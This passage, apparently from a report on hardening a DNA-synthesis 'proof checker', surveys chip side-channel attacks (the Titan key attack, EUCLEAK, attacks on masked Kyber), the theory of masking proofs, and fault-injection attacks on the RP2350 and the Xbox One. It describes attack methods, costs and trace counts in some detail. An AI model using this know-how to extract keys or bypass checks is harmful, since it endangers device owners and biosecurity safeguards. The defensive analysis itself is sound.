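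That software's defences included using the same number of steps for every nonce, adding random delays, and doing a dummy addition whenever a step had nothing to add. Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021), in the conference version of *A Side Journey To Titan*, describe months of failed attempts before they found four peaks in the electromagnetic signal whose height depended on bits of the nonce. A machine-learning program then sorted the recordings into groups without labelled examples. The dummy additions could make a 0 look like a 1 but not the reverse, so the researchers relied only on bits that looked like 0.

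The researchers recorded 6,000 signatures from the Titan and kept 156 in which the nonce seemed to contain at least five zeros in a row. Seven of these guesses later proved wrong. The researchers drew random sets of 80 signatures from the 156 and fed them to a lattice-reduction program, which looks for unusually small solutions to a system of equations. Five known bits from each of 80 nonces make 400 bits, more than enough to determine a 256-bit key. The program found the key after a few tens of attempts.

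NXP confirmed that all versions of its elliptic-curve library up to 2.9 were vulnerable on the affected chip families. NinjaLab lists 13 affected products or product lines, including an older YubiKey and several NXP smart cards. Google put the researchers in its hall of fame but paid no reward, because it considered the flaw NXP's problem. PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys* reports Google's view that the attack did not materially weaken the Titan's protection against remote attackers. Lomne and Roche agreed that people were safer with the key than without one. The chip was old and its family's certificates had already lapsed. NXP had since released two newer families that, as far as NinjaLab knew, did not have the flaw.

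### EUCLEAK

NXP's chip was out of date, but Roche's next target still had current certificates at the highest level. The YubiKey 5, the most widespread login device of its kind, used the SLE78, an Infineon secure element. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) again studied a smart card with a similar chip that accepted his own keys. He found no weakness in the longest part of the signing calculation, but noticed that a shorter part, the calculation of *u*⁻¹, varied in duration.

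Infineon's software calculated *u*⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and so on until nothing is left. To invert 5 with *N* = 17, it divides 17 by 5 (3, remainder 2), then 5 by 2 (2, remainder 1), then 2 by 1 (2, remainder 0). The quotients 3, 2, 2 identify the input, because

17/5 = 3 + 1/(2 + 1/2)

Someone who knows that *N* is 17 and sees these quotients can calculate the 5. With a real nonce, about half the quotients are enough.

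The chip leaked the quotients less directly. The time each step took depended on how much longer one number was than the other, and the division inside the step leaked further information. Roche wrote a program that guessed the first few bits of the input, simulated the opening steps and rejected every guess whose simulation did not match the recording. It then extended the surviving guesses by a few more bits and repeated the test.

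Infineon's defence against this kind of leak was to multiply the nonce by a random number before the inversion, so that an attacker who recovered the input would learn only the product. A random number as long as the nonce would have made the product useless to an attacker, but Infineon's was only 32 bits long, which is short enough to try every possible value.

Roche recorded 200 signatures from a YubiKey whose signing key he did not know. He selected six that were easy to analyse, and five of them each gave him the complete key.

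| | Titan key | YubiKey 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop the attack | More than 4 months | About 2 years, with long pauses |
| Equipment | About $12,000 | About €10,000, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope that Roche thinks was unnecessary |
| Signatures recorded | 6,000 in about 6 hours | 200 in about 5 minutes |
| Time with the device | Up to 10 hours | Under an hour (estimate) |
| Analysis afterwards | Less than a day | About 24 hours, mostly manual |

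The estimates of time with the device include opening it and reassembling it so that its user would not notice. The researchers had not worked out how to do this neatly, but an owner attacking his own device would not need to.

Roche contacted the companies in April 2024. Within a week, Yubico acknowledged that every YubiKey 5 was affected. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and on 6 May it released firmware with the new library. Roche examined two new keys and found neither had the flaw. Keys sold before then remain vulnerable because their firmware cannot be updated. In July Infineon told him it had a working patch that made the random multiplier as long as the nonce. The patch had not been through certification when he published in September, and he expected most vulnerable chips to stay unpatched until their owners replaced them.

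He suspected that the flaw affected every Infineon security chip running the company's library, including its TPMs. He extracted keys only from the smart card and the YubiKey. He measured the same leak on a newer Infineon chip without completing the attack, and saw only a similar pattern on a TPM. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied his suspicion about the other chips. Some large card makers write their own cryptographic software for these chips, so an Infineon chip is not necessarily vulnerable.

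### How so many evaluations missed it

Roche estimates that the flaw was at least 14 years old. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. Roche's account suggests two reasons the evaluations missed the flaw. One laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all of them, so they were not 80 independent attempts to find a flaw. Researchers had also considered this version of Euclid's algorithm safe because nobody had published a side-channel attack on it. Evaluators who concentrated on known attacks would have had little reason to examine it closely.

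A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a chip resists the attacks its evaluators thought of, but much weaker evidence that it resists unpublished ones. Makers also keep their cryptographic software secret, so fewer people can look for mistakes. One researcher succeeded despite this secrecy, working on and off with fairly modest equipment, and a state could assign a full-time team to each major chip.

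Smaller features and faster clocks do not necessarily stop a chip from leaking secrets. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) describes tests on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Fairphone 4 smartphone. Phone processors now have features below 10 nanometres and clocks above 2 gigahertz, which might have hidden the signal, but the tests still recovered ECDSA secrets. These were general-purpose processors, not certified secure elements, so the result is better evidence that modern chips can be measured than that their best protections can be defeated.

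Switching to signatures that resist quantum computers does not remove the danger either. In ML-DSA, the main US standard of this kind, part of each signature has the form *z* = *y* + *cs*, where *z* and *c* are public, *s* belongs to the private key and *y* is a fresh secret. An attacker who learned *y* could solve for *s*, much as an attacker who learns an ECDSA nonce can solve for the key.

### What this means for a proof checker

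Attacks like NinjaLab's would copy a proof checker's signing key, and its owner, unlike a thief, could spend months recording signatures.

Login services have a partial defence against cloned devices. Each device counts its signatures, so a count that repeats or goes backwards shows that a second copy exists. A DNA synthesiser could check this count too, but the owner could stop using the real device and use only the clone, which would continue the count without a gap.

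Replacing the key regularly would help against attacks that need thousands of traces, but it would not have stopped EUCLEAK, which needed only one well-chosen signature. Designers could also avoid chips that are sold in a more open form, since both NinjaLab attacks depended on practising with such a product.

Side channels are nevertheless easier to fix than the weaknesses that ion beams exploit. Infineon fixed its leak by using a longer random number, and the designers of a proof checker would have to secure only the few operations that use the signing key. But they would find it hard to be sure they had found every leak in those operations, since evaluators missed Infineon's for 14 years.

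## Can a mathematical proof guarantee that a chip does not leak?

Evaluators missed Infineon's leak partly because they concentrated on attacks they already knew. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given strength, including those nobody has invented yet. In *Private Circuits*, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner (2003) showed how to rebuild any circuit so that such a proof applies to it. They argued that shielding, added capacitors and similar defences each work only against the side channels their designer had in mind. Their method requires the designer to estimate how much information could leak, but not how.

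Their method is a form of masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. To mask a bit *a* with two shares, the chip picks a random bit *a₀* and sets *a₁* = *a* + *a₀*. Here + means addition modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and the two shares add up to *a*. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever *a* is, so an attacker who sees only one share learns nothing about *a*. With more shares, an attacker who is missing even one still learns nothing.

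The chip draws new shares for every run, so *a₀* from one run and *a₁* from another do not add up to *a*. This defeats the pay-TV pirates' trick of repeating a transaction and combining recordings of different wires.

Infineon's random multiplier was a similar mask. Anyone who had tried to prove that it hid the nonce would have found the mistake, because the product of the nonce and a 32-bit multiplier still depends on the nonce.

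### An AND gate that hides its inputs

A masked chip has to calculate with shares without ever putting them together. Addition is easy, because the chip can add *a₀* to *b₀* and *a₁* to *b₁* separately. The AND of two bits is their product, which is harder:

*ab* = (*a₀* + *a₁*)(*b₀* + *b₁*) = *a₀b₀* + *a₀b₁* + *a₁b₀* + *a₁b₁*

The chip has to add up these four products without exposing *a* or *b* along the way. With two shares, the gate that Ishai and colleagues designed uses one fresh random bit *r* and has two outputs:

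*c₀* = *a₀b₀* + *r*

*c₁* = *a₁b₁* + ((*r* + *a₀b₁*) + *a₁b₀*)

Adding the outputs cancels *r* and leaves all four products, so *c₀* + *c₁* = *ab*. If the shares of *a* and *b* are independent of each other, no single wire in the gate depends on either secret:

- The input shares and *r* are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Each product is 1 only when two independent random bits are both 1. This happens a quarter of the time, whatever *a* and *b* are.
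- Every other wire carries a sum that includes *r* once, so it is also 0 or 1 with equal probability.

An attacker with one needle therefore learns nothing, wherever the needle is placed. But this depends on the order of the additions. If the chip calculated *a₀b₁* + *a₁b₀* first and added *r* afterwards, the wire between the two steps would carry a bit equal to *a₀b* + *ab₀*. That bit is always 0 when *a* and *b* are both 0, and is 1 half the time otherwise, so an attacker with a needle on that wire would learn something about the secrets.

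Designers also have to be careful when they connect gates. Suppose both inputs of the gate are the same bit, split into the same shares. The product *a₀b₁* is then *a₀a₁*, which is never 1 when *a* is 1 but is 1 half the time when *a* is 0. Designers usually "refresh" one input first by replacing its shares with new random ones that have the same sum.

The general theorem uses the probing model, in which an attacker can read any *t* wires in each clock cycle. A circuit is secure in this model if someone who did not know the secret could produce readings with exactly the same statistics as the attacker's. The basic proof needs 2*t* + 1 shares, and a small change to the gate reduces this to *t* + 1. The computation and randomness each gate needs grow with the square of the number of shares. A gate with two shares calculates four products and uses one random bit, while a gate with six shares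 calculates 36 products and uses 15 random bits.

The number of wires an attacker can read is a reasonable measure of an attack with needles, since a station with five needles costs considerably more than one with a single needle. Ishai and colleagues did not try to stop an attacker who can read every wire, because an earlier theorem shows that stopping one is impossible in general.

### Why masking needs noise

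A power trace contains a little information about every wire, mixed with noise. An attacker who measures power therefore learns something about all the shares at once, and masking helps only if these noisy readings are hard to combine.

If each bit is written as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, the secret is the product of its shares, so an attacker can estimate it by multiplying measurements of the individual shares. If each measurement has a correlation of ρ with its share, the product of *d* measurements has a correlation of only ρ*ᵈ* with the secret. The number of traces an attack needs is about 28 divided by the square of the correlation, or 28/ρ²*ᵈ* in this case. When ρ is small, ρ² is roughly the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise), so the number of traces grows roughly as one over this ratio, raised to the power of the number of shares.

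For a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, this gives:

| Shares | Factor | Traces needed | Time at 1,000 signatures a second | Time at one signature a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 10² | 2,800 | 3 seconds | 2 days |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 280,000 | 5 minutes | 6 months |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 28 million | 8 hours | 53 years |

The last column is encouraging for a proof checker, because a device that approves DNA orders rarely needs to sign quickly. The figures assume that each signature gives the attacker only one useful measurement and the attacker cannot disable the limit on the signing rate.

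At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, ρ² is one half, so each added share only doubles the number of traces the attacker needs, and with a stronger signal the gain shrinks towards zero. Masking then makes the chip larger and slower for little benefit. More shares can even help the attacker a little. In a gate with six shares, *a₀* goes into six products, so the attacker can average six readings of it from a single trace. Jahandideh, Mennink and Batina (2026), in *Leakage-Diagrams, Importance Sampling, and Composition in the Random Probing Model*, warn that when noise is low, adding shares does not automatically make a full implementation harder to attack.

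### Proofs for noisy measurements

In 1999, Suresh Chari and colleagues at IBM proved that the number of noisy measurements needed to recover a masked bit grows exponentially with the number of shares. Their proof covered only leakage from the shares themselves, but a chip also leaks while it calculates with them.

Prouff and Rivain (2013), in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks*, extended the analysis to a complete cipher in which every elementary operation leaks a noisy signal. But they had to assume that the component that refreshes the shares leaks nothing. They also assumed random messages and an attacker who does not combine the leaks with known messages and their encrypted versions, although real attackers routinely do.

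Duc, Dziembowski and Faust (2014), in *Unifying Leakage Models*, removed these assumptions by connecting noisy measurements to the probing model in two steps. They first showed that noisy measurements are no more useful to an attacker than seeing each value exactly with a small probability ε and otherwise seeing nothing. They then showed that if ε is small enough, the attacker will almost never see more than *t* values, so the 2003 theorem applies. Masking designed to resist probing needles therefore also resists power analysis, provided there is enough noise.

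Unfortunately, the proof requires a lot of noise. Let δ measure how far a typical measurement moves the attacker's beliefs about a value from a blind guess, with 0 meaning not at all. Obremski, Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *Improved Reductions from Noisy to Bounded and Probing Leakages via Hockey-Stick Divergences* that the 2014 proof sets ε, the attacker's chance of seeing each value, to δ multiplied by the number of values the data could take. A byte has 256 possible values, so even a δ of 0.001 gives the attacker a 26% chance of seeing each byte. The post-quantum algorithm Kyber uses numbers with 3,329 possible values, so the proof gives no guarantee unless δ is below about 0.0003.

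This penalty may come from the method of proof more than from the physics. Obremski and colleagues note that it does not seem to appear with realistic signals. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to remove it, but each improvement has had a drawback. *Noisy Leakage Revisited* (Dziembowski, Faust and Skorski, 2015) required much less noise but again assumed leak-free refreshing. Its bound also did not improve if a designer added more noise than the proof required.

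Masure and Standaert (2023), in *Prouff & Rivain's Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, obtained bounds that a designer could meet with a reasonable number of shares and amount of noise, but they too assumed leak-free refreshing. Other researchers then found two flaws in the published paper. Masure and Standaert corrected one theorem and deleted a separate section they could not repair. A proof checked by computer would avoid such errors but could still rest on a wrong assumption about the chip.

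*A Decade of Masking Security Proofs* (Masure, 2025) gives a simple bound of (2δ)*ᵈ* on what the measurements reveal about a value that is stored in *d* shares but not computed on. With six shares and a δ of 0.05, the bound is one in a million. With a δ of 0.5 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Proving an equally good bound for a whole calculation is difficult, and Masure told his audience that there was "no easy fix currently".

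Several newer papers have narrowed the gap. *A Decomposition Approach for Evaluating Security of Masking* (2025) gives tight bounds on an attacker's success even when noise is low, and an optimal version of the step from noisy measurements to the random-probing model. In *A Formal Security Proof of Masking* (2025), Ueno, Inoue and colleagues avoid that model, get a tighter bound, and identify exactly which conditions let masking become arbitrarily secure as shares are added. In *Bypassing the Random-Probing Model in Masking Security Proofs* (2026), Béguinot, Brian and Masure also look for a way to avoid the model, because they consider its noise requirement often prohibitive for post-quantum algorithms.

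### How real circuits recombine the shares

All these proofs assume that each wire in a circuit carries one value and leaks independently of the others. Real circuits violate this assumption in several ways.

The most familiar problem is the glitch, a brief wrong value that appears on a wire because signals reach a gate at different times. Suppose the wire for *r* starts at 0 and the random bit arrives slightly late. Until the bit arrives, the AND gate adds *a₀b₁* and *a₁b₀* without it, which is the unsafe order of addition described earlier. A wire then briefly carries a value that depends on *a* and *b*, and the chip's power use reflects that value.

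Shares can also affect each other. When a processor stores *a₁* in a register that still holds *a₀*, its power use depends on which bits change. Those are the bits in which the two shares differ, so the attacker is measuring *a₀* + *a₁*, which is the secret. This can happen even if no instruction in the program combines the shares. Neighbouring wires and a shared power supply can cause similar coupling.

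Svetla Nikova, Christian Rechberger and Vincent Rijmen proposed a defence against glitches in 2006, called a threshold implementation. They build the circuit for each output share so that it never receives one of the shares of each input. With three shares, an AND gate can work like this:

*c₀* = *a₁b₁* + *a₁b₂* + *a₂b₁*

*c₁* = *a₂b₂* + *a₂b₀* + *a₀b₂*

*c₂* = *a₀b₀* + *a₀b₁* + *a₁b₀*

The three outputs together contain all nine products, so they add up to *ab*. The circuit for *c₀* has no connection to *a₀* or *b₀*, so no glitch inside it can reveal *a* or *b*, whatever order the signals arrive in. This design needs a third share. It also needs extra random bits, because its outputs are not random enough to feed safely into another gate.

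Later researchers developed a "robust" probing model, in which a needle on a wire gives the attacker every stored value that feeds into that wire, since a glitch could expose any of them. A needle can also give the values on neighbouring wires, or two successive values in one register, which is a circuit that holds a value until the next tick of the clock. Designers then have to prove security against this stronger attacker. They commonly place registers so that no sum continues until its random bit has arrived. *Hardware Private Circuits* (2021) develops masked gates that withstand glitches and that designers can connect without a new proof for each combination.

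Robust models are clearly better, but they include only the physical effects their designers knew about. This partly removes the advantage claimed for proofs, which is that they cover unknown attacks.

### Six shares of Kyber

Too little noise is harder to fix than a glitch. Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner (2022) showed how much a lack of noise matters in *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*. Kyber, which was about to become a US standard, lets two computers derive a shared secret session key from a 256-bit message. "Fifth-order" means the chip splits each secret into six shares.

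The attack targeted a routine that turns each message bit into a number. For each share, the routine expands a single bit into a word of all 0s or all 1s. These two words differ in every bit, so processing them uses very different amounts of power, which noise hardly hides.

The researchers trained neural networks on 30,000 traces from the device under attack. They could do this because anyone can encrypt a chosen message with the device's public key and have the device decrypt it. Networks had trouble learning to combine five or six shares from scratch, so the researchers started each one from part of a network already trained on one share fewer. The first bits of each byte leaked most. Altering the encrypted message let the researchers move the other bits into those positions, but this required four traces per message.

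| Shares | Complete messages recovered from four traces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.56% |

The sixth share appears effective only when the attacker does not repeat the measurement. With five repetitions, 20 traces in all, Dubrova and colleagues recovered 87% of the messages from six shares. The chip drew new shares each time, so the mistakes in different repetitions were independent and a majority vote removed most of them. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, by contrast, an attack on six shares would take about 10¹⁰ times as many traces as an attack on an unmasked chip.

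The team attacked a test program, not a commercial product. No higher-order version of Kyber was publicly available, so they extended a two-share program themselves, changing only the routine they meant to attack. They ran it on a general-purpose processor at 24 megahertz, on a board made for this kind of measurement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against certified secure elements, but good evidence that the number of shares means little without a measurement of noise.

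Later attacks succeeded against implementations that the attackers had not designed. Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova (2023) recovered keys from a published higher-order version of Kyber by attacking the step that converts one kind of share into another. Ji and Dubrova, in *A Side-Channel Attack on a Masked Hardware Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber*, broke a version built as a circuit instead of a program, the first such attack on protected Kyber hardware. Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne (2026) recovered the full long-term key from a two-share version at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.67. They describe this as very noisy, but it is not very noisy for masking, because adding a share multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by only about 2.5.

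*t-Probing (In-)Security* (2026) reports an attack on a step of post-quantum cryptography that its designers had masked with eleven shares and proved secure in the probing model. The attack needed only one trace and no labelled examples. It does not contradict the theorem, which covers an attacker who sees at most ten wires. When noise is low enough, a single trace shows the attacker far more than that.

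### Changing the key before it leaks

Masking is meant to reduce what each use of a key reveals, whereas leakage-resilient cryptography allows for some leakage from every use and changes the key before the leaks add up. If each use of a 128-bit key reveals at most 10 bits, thirteen uses could reveal all of it. If the device replaces the key after every use, the attacker gets at most 10 bits about any one key.

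Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin laid the groundwork in 2004 by assuming that "only computation leaks information", so that data in memory is safe while the chip is not using it. Without this assumption, a leak could depend in any way on the chip's whole state. Because each key depends on the one before, such a leak could reveal one bit of the hundredth key at every step, and the attacker would know that key before the device reached it. In 2008 Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak designed a cipher that keeps its state in two halves and uses them alternately. Under the assumption, each leak depends on only one half, which is not enough to calculate future keys. The cipher stays secure however much it leaks in total, provided that each step leaks only a little.

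Industry had used a simpler version for years. Many payment terminals use DUKPT, a scheme from the 1980s that derives a new key for every transaction and erases the old one. Newer designs combine the two defences. As Obremski and colleagues describe, a chip can use heavy masking for the few operations that involve its long-term key, and lighter protection for the short-lived keys derived from that key. Ascon, which NIST standardised in 2025 for small devices, suits this approach because only the start and end of each encryption use the long-term key directly.

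However, limiting the average leak is not enough to protect a key. Obremski and colleagues compare a measurement that always reveals one bit of an *n*-bit key with one that reveals the whole key once in *n* attempts and otherwise nothing. The two leak about the same amount by standard measures of information, but an attacker could expect the second, which EUCLEAK more closely resembled, to reveal a 128-bit key after about 128 attempts.

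Proof-checking hardware would have a further difficulty, because the synthesiser verifies approvals with a fixed public key, and an ordinary signature scheme such as ECDSA cannot change the private key without changing the public one. Hash-based signatures can avoid this because one public key can cover many private keys that each sign once. If the synthesiser accepted only one signature from each private key, an attacker who extracted one key could forge a single approval and would have to repeat the attack to forge another, whereas a stolen ECDSA key works indefinitely.

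### What the proof covers

The 2003 theorem assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power or ingenuity. If an attacker can read only *t* wires, no analysis by a person or an AI system will extract the secret. This is a stronger guarantee than any certificate provides. Masure points out that a laboratory's attacks establish a chip's security only until someone finds better attacks, while a proof lasts but may require more protection than the chip needs.

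But whether the attacker is limited in that way is an empirical question, and it depends partly on the attacker, because measurement noise comes from the instrument as well as the chip. An evaluator may measure a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 over a closed package, while a state's laboratory may do much better with a tiny coil above the bare silicon. If the laboratory achieved 0.1, an attack on three shares would need about 28,000 traces instead of 28 million. Designers can allow a margin for better instruments, but they can only guess how large it should be.

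Some attacks fall outside the model. Ishai and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot move the needles during a clock cycle. *Chypnosis* reports an attack that stopped the clock and scanned the stored values with a laser, which gives an attacker as long as necessary to read every share. The ion-beam attack on the RP2350's memory worked with the power off, so splitting a key stored there into shares would not have made it safer. The assumption that only computation leaks would not have held either.

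The theorem also covers only an attacker who reads values from wires. In the two-share AND gate, an attacker who forces *r* to stay at 0 removes the protection from the inner sum, and a single needle there picks up a value that depends on *a* and *b*. Neither the forced wire nor the needle would have revealed anything alone, so separate proofs against each would miss the combination. *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) needed a new construction for attackers who can alter wires, and it proves that the circuit's internal state stays secret. Secrecy alone would not stop someone from making a proof checker skip its check.

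## How can a brief disturbance make a chip skip a check?

Fault injection could make a proof checker approve a request it has just rejected. A single fault may be enough if it occurs when the device acts on the result of its check.

### Why a disturbed chip computes wrongly

At each tick of a processor's clock, the registers store whatever values are on their input wires, and the logic between them starts on the next step. The result is right only if every signal reaches its register before the next tick. A chip running at 150 megahertz ticks every 6.7 nanoseconds, so a signal that takes 5 nanoseconds arrives in time.

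Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Giller (2015) explains in *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks* that a dip in the supply voltage therefore delays the signals inside the chip. If a signal takes 7 nanoseconds instead of 5 to reach a register, and the clock ticks before it arrives, the register stores an old or half-finished value. A clock attack has the same effect by making the next tick come early.

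The other two methods act on the circuit directly. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces voltages in the wires beneath it. A laser pulse frees electrons in the silicon, and the resulting current can switch a transistor or flip a stored bit. *How to use EMFI on SoC* (Aboulkassimi, 2023) classifies voltage and clock faults as global, and electromagnetic and laser faults as local.

| Method | What it disturbs | Access needed | Equipment |
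|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | Everything on one supply line | Wires on the circuit board | Very cheap |
| Clock change | Everything that uses the clock | An external clock input, which many chips lack | Very cheap |
| Electromagnetic pulse | The area under the coil | Usually a closed package | Cheap to professional |
| Laser pulse | A few transistors | An opened package | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars |

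The local methods have become much cheaper. CNX Software's *PicoEMP* (2025) describes an open-source pulse generator for hobbyists and teachers. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* reports that commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000 and effective alternatives as little as $10,000. It also reports that two hackers planned to publish a design that would cost about $500.

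If the wrong value is data, the calculation goes wrong, but if it is an instruction, the processor does something else, which often amounts to skipping a step. *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3* (Delvaux, Mune and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers almost never know for certain which instruction they corrupted. They do not need to, because they can try thousands of pulses and keep the ones that work. Timing was the hard part of the ESP32 attack, because a pulse worked over a fairly large part of the chip's surface but only at particular moments.

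### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997) showed in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* that a single fault can also reveal the private key used for RSA signatures.

An RSA public key consists of an exponent *e* and a number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. If the primes are 5 and 11, *N* is 55. If *e* is 3, the private exponent is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40. To sign the message 2, the chip calculates 2²⁷ and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55.

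Many chips save time by working with the two primes separately. Dividing 2²⁷ by 5 leaves 3, and dividing it by 11 leaves 7. The signature is 18, the only number below 55 with both remainders. Anyone can verify it by cubing it and dividing by 55: 18³ = 5,832 = 106 × 55 + 2, and the remainder, 2, is the message.

Now suppose that a fault spoils the first half of the calculation, so that the chip gets 4 instead of 3. It combines 4 and 7 into the wrong signature 29. The attacker cubes this and subtracts the message:

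29³ − 2 = 24,387

The half that used 11 was correct, so 11 divides this number. The half that used 5 was wrong, so 5 does not. The greatest common divisor therefore gives away one of the primes:

gcd(24,387, 55) = 11

Dividing 55 by 11 gives the other prime, 5, and the private exponent can be computed from the two primes. The method also works on a real key with hundreds of digits, because computers find greatest common divisors quickly. The original attack compared the wrong signature with a correct one (29 − 18 = 11), but Arjen Lenstra then pointed out that the wrong signature is enough.

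A chip can protect itself by verifying each signature before releasing it. Cubing the faulty signature, 29, leaves a remainder of 24 instead of 2, so the chip would withhold it. But this adds another yes-or-no decision, which a second fault might make the chip skip.

Similar attacks work on ciphers. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning AES Key Recovery Using Voltage Fault Injection on ESP32-S3* (2026) describes how a researcher, Bedri Zija, disturbed a chip's AES circuit partway through an encryption. The errors spread through the remaining rounds in a pattern that depends on the key, and a few wrong outputs revealed all 128 bits of it. He did not have to open the chip. Espressif has no complete fix for the affected models.

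### The RP2350 challenge

The best public record of faults that make a chip skip a check comes from the RP2350, the Raspberry Pi microcontroller whose memory IOActive imaged with an ion beam. A feature called secure boot lets the RP2350 run only software that the chip's owner has signed. Like a proof checker, it does an elaborate calculation and then acts on a yes-or-no result.

The designers of the Pico 2's microcontroller, which sells for about a dollar, expected fault attacks. They gave it four glitch detectors, which reset the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a "redundancy coprocessor" that checks that the program runs its steps in the right order. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI countermeasures* (2025) suggests that the chip may be one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on the market.

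In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The company's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries, three of which used faults. It paid each the full $20,000. A fifth attack came from Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip.

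Aedan Cullen attacked the chip while it was reading its permanent security settings. To detect a power failure, the chip also read a known "guard" value just before or after each important setting. But when the memory lost power, it kept returning the last value it had read. Cullen cut the power just after a guard read, so the chip used the guard value as its settings. That value happened to turn debugging back on. Debugging gives an engineer, or an attacker, direct access to a chip's memory and processor.

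Marius Muench sent the chip an ordinary restart command and used a voltage dip to make it skip one instruction. The chip then treated the command as a special one that starts a program at an address of his choice. The code that received the command was protected against faults, but a later function relied on its input already being safe. The attack took him several months and involved many dead ends.

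Kévin Courdesses built his own laser system on a limited budget. One pulse made the chip calculate its fingerprint of the software from other data he had supplied. If that data was properly signed software, the signature check correctly accepted it, but the chip then ran his unsigned program.

Hextree used two electromagnetic pulses during a single start-up to stop the chip from locking part of its memory, and the attack worked fairly reliably. The chip's maker concluded that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it is to cause several faults, and how much laser attacks cost.

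About a year after the launch, Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, that fixed these four weaknesses and added further defences to the start-up code. About a year later, *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) reported a successful attack on the A4 by Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency.

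The laboratory set up its own A4 chip as in the challenge, with debugging permanently disabled and the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity. The designers had protected the permanent setting by storing it in eight copies, but they had also provided a register that let trusted software override it. Changing two bits in that register was enough to re-enable debugging. The researchers found the register by looking for the faint light that working transistors give off, then set the two bits with laser pulses at two nearby spots. With debugging restored, they restarted the chip in a way that halted it before its software could lock the memory, and read out the secret.

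The attack used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, and preparing the chip destroyed its package. Courdesses spent far less, so the revision probably did make the chip harder to break. But that figure is for a well-equipped laboratory, and a cheaper set-up might also work. On a proof checker, the same last step could expose the signing key.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted attackers for about 12 years before Markus Gaasedelen broke it with two voltage dips in a single start-up. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of his conference talk, explains why he targeted the boot ROM, the first program the console runs. Microsoft could replace every later layer of software after a break, but it could not replace the boot ROM because it is part of the silicon.

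The code was small, and its designers expected glitches. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* lists 37 pauses of random length, which made up about half of what the processor did during this stage, and 13 checkpoints that reset the console if a step was missing. The processor also divided its memory into 12 regions, so an attacker who took over one part of the program could not reach the rest.

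Gaasedelen couldn't see what the console was doing, so he began by measuring its power use. An early glitch switched its disabled diagnostic messages back on, and he could tell from them how far each start-up had got. He also found an electrical signal he could use to time his pulses. His first dip made the processor skip the loop that sets up the memory regions. The second came while the processor was copying data he had written, and made it jump into that data and run it as a program.

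Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that each dip succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed together about once in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right timing took millions of restarts, which wore out several of the console's memory chips. Once the timing was known, the attack took between one and 30 minutes and needed only a cheap microcontroller, a simple switch and a few wires. It gave the attacker control of the console before any signature check, and no update can fix the flaw.

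The twelve years are a poor guide to how long a determined attempt takes. Gaasedelen, who had never carried out a glitch attack before, started in early 2024 and needed about two years, with some help from AI in writing emulators. But his attack works only on the original model. Microsoft turned on glitch detectors at the end of 2014, and *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists glitch protection as a feature of the later Xbox One X. Gaasedelen suspects that a glitch could defeat the logic that reads those detectors, but he has not tried it.

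### What the defences cost an attacker

IOActive measured how much the RP2350's glitch detectors help. Its researchers used voltage dips to try to disturb a simple counting loop running on the chip. With the detectors off, the best success rate was almost 14%. The second-lowest of the four sensitivity levels made no difference, and at the next level nearly 7% of attempts still succeeded. At the highest level, only about one attempt in 625,000 succeeded without setting off an alarm.

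That is an improvement of more than 80,000 times, but the attack still took less than six hours on average at 30 attempts a second. The conditions were ideal for the attack, because the loop repeated the vulnerable instruction constantly and the researchers controlled the chip completely. IOActive thinks a real attack of this kind could take several months.

Detectors also miss some disturbances. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the RP2350's detectors suited a 150-megahertz clock, but the code that Muench attacked ran on a slower one. The supply line that Cullen attacked had no detector. Electromagnetic and laser pulses can disturb one part of the chip without reaching the detectors in other parts.

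The response to an alarm may matter as much as the detector. The RP2350 only resets, so an attacker can try again a fraction of a second after a failed attempt. If a proof checker erased its signing key instead, an attacker using voltage dips would probably trigger the erasure long before succeeding. The attacker could still practise on other chips of the same type.

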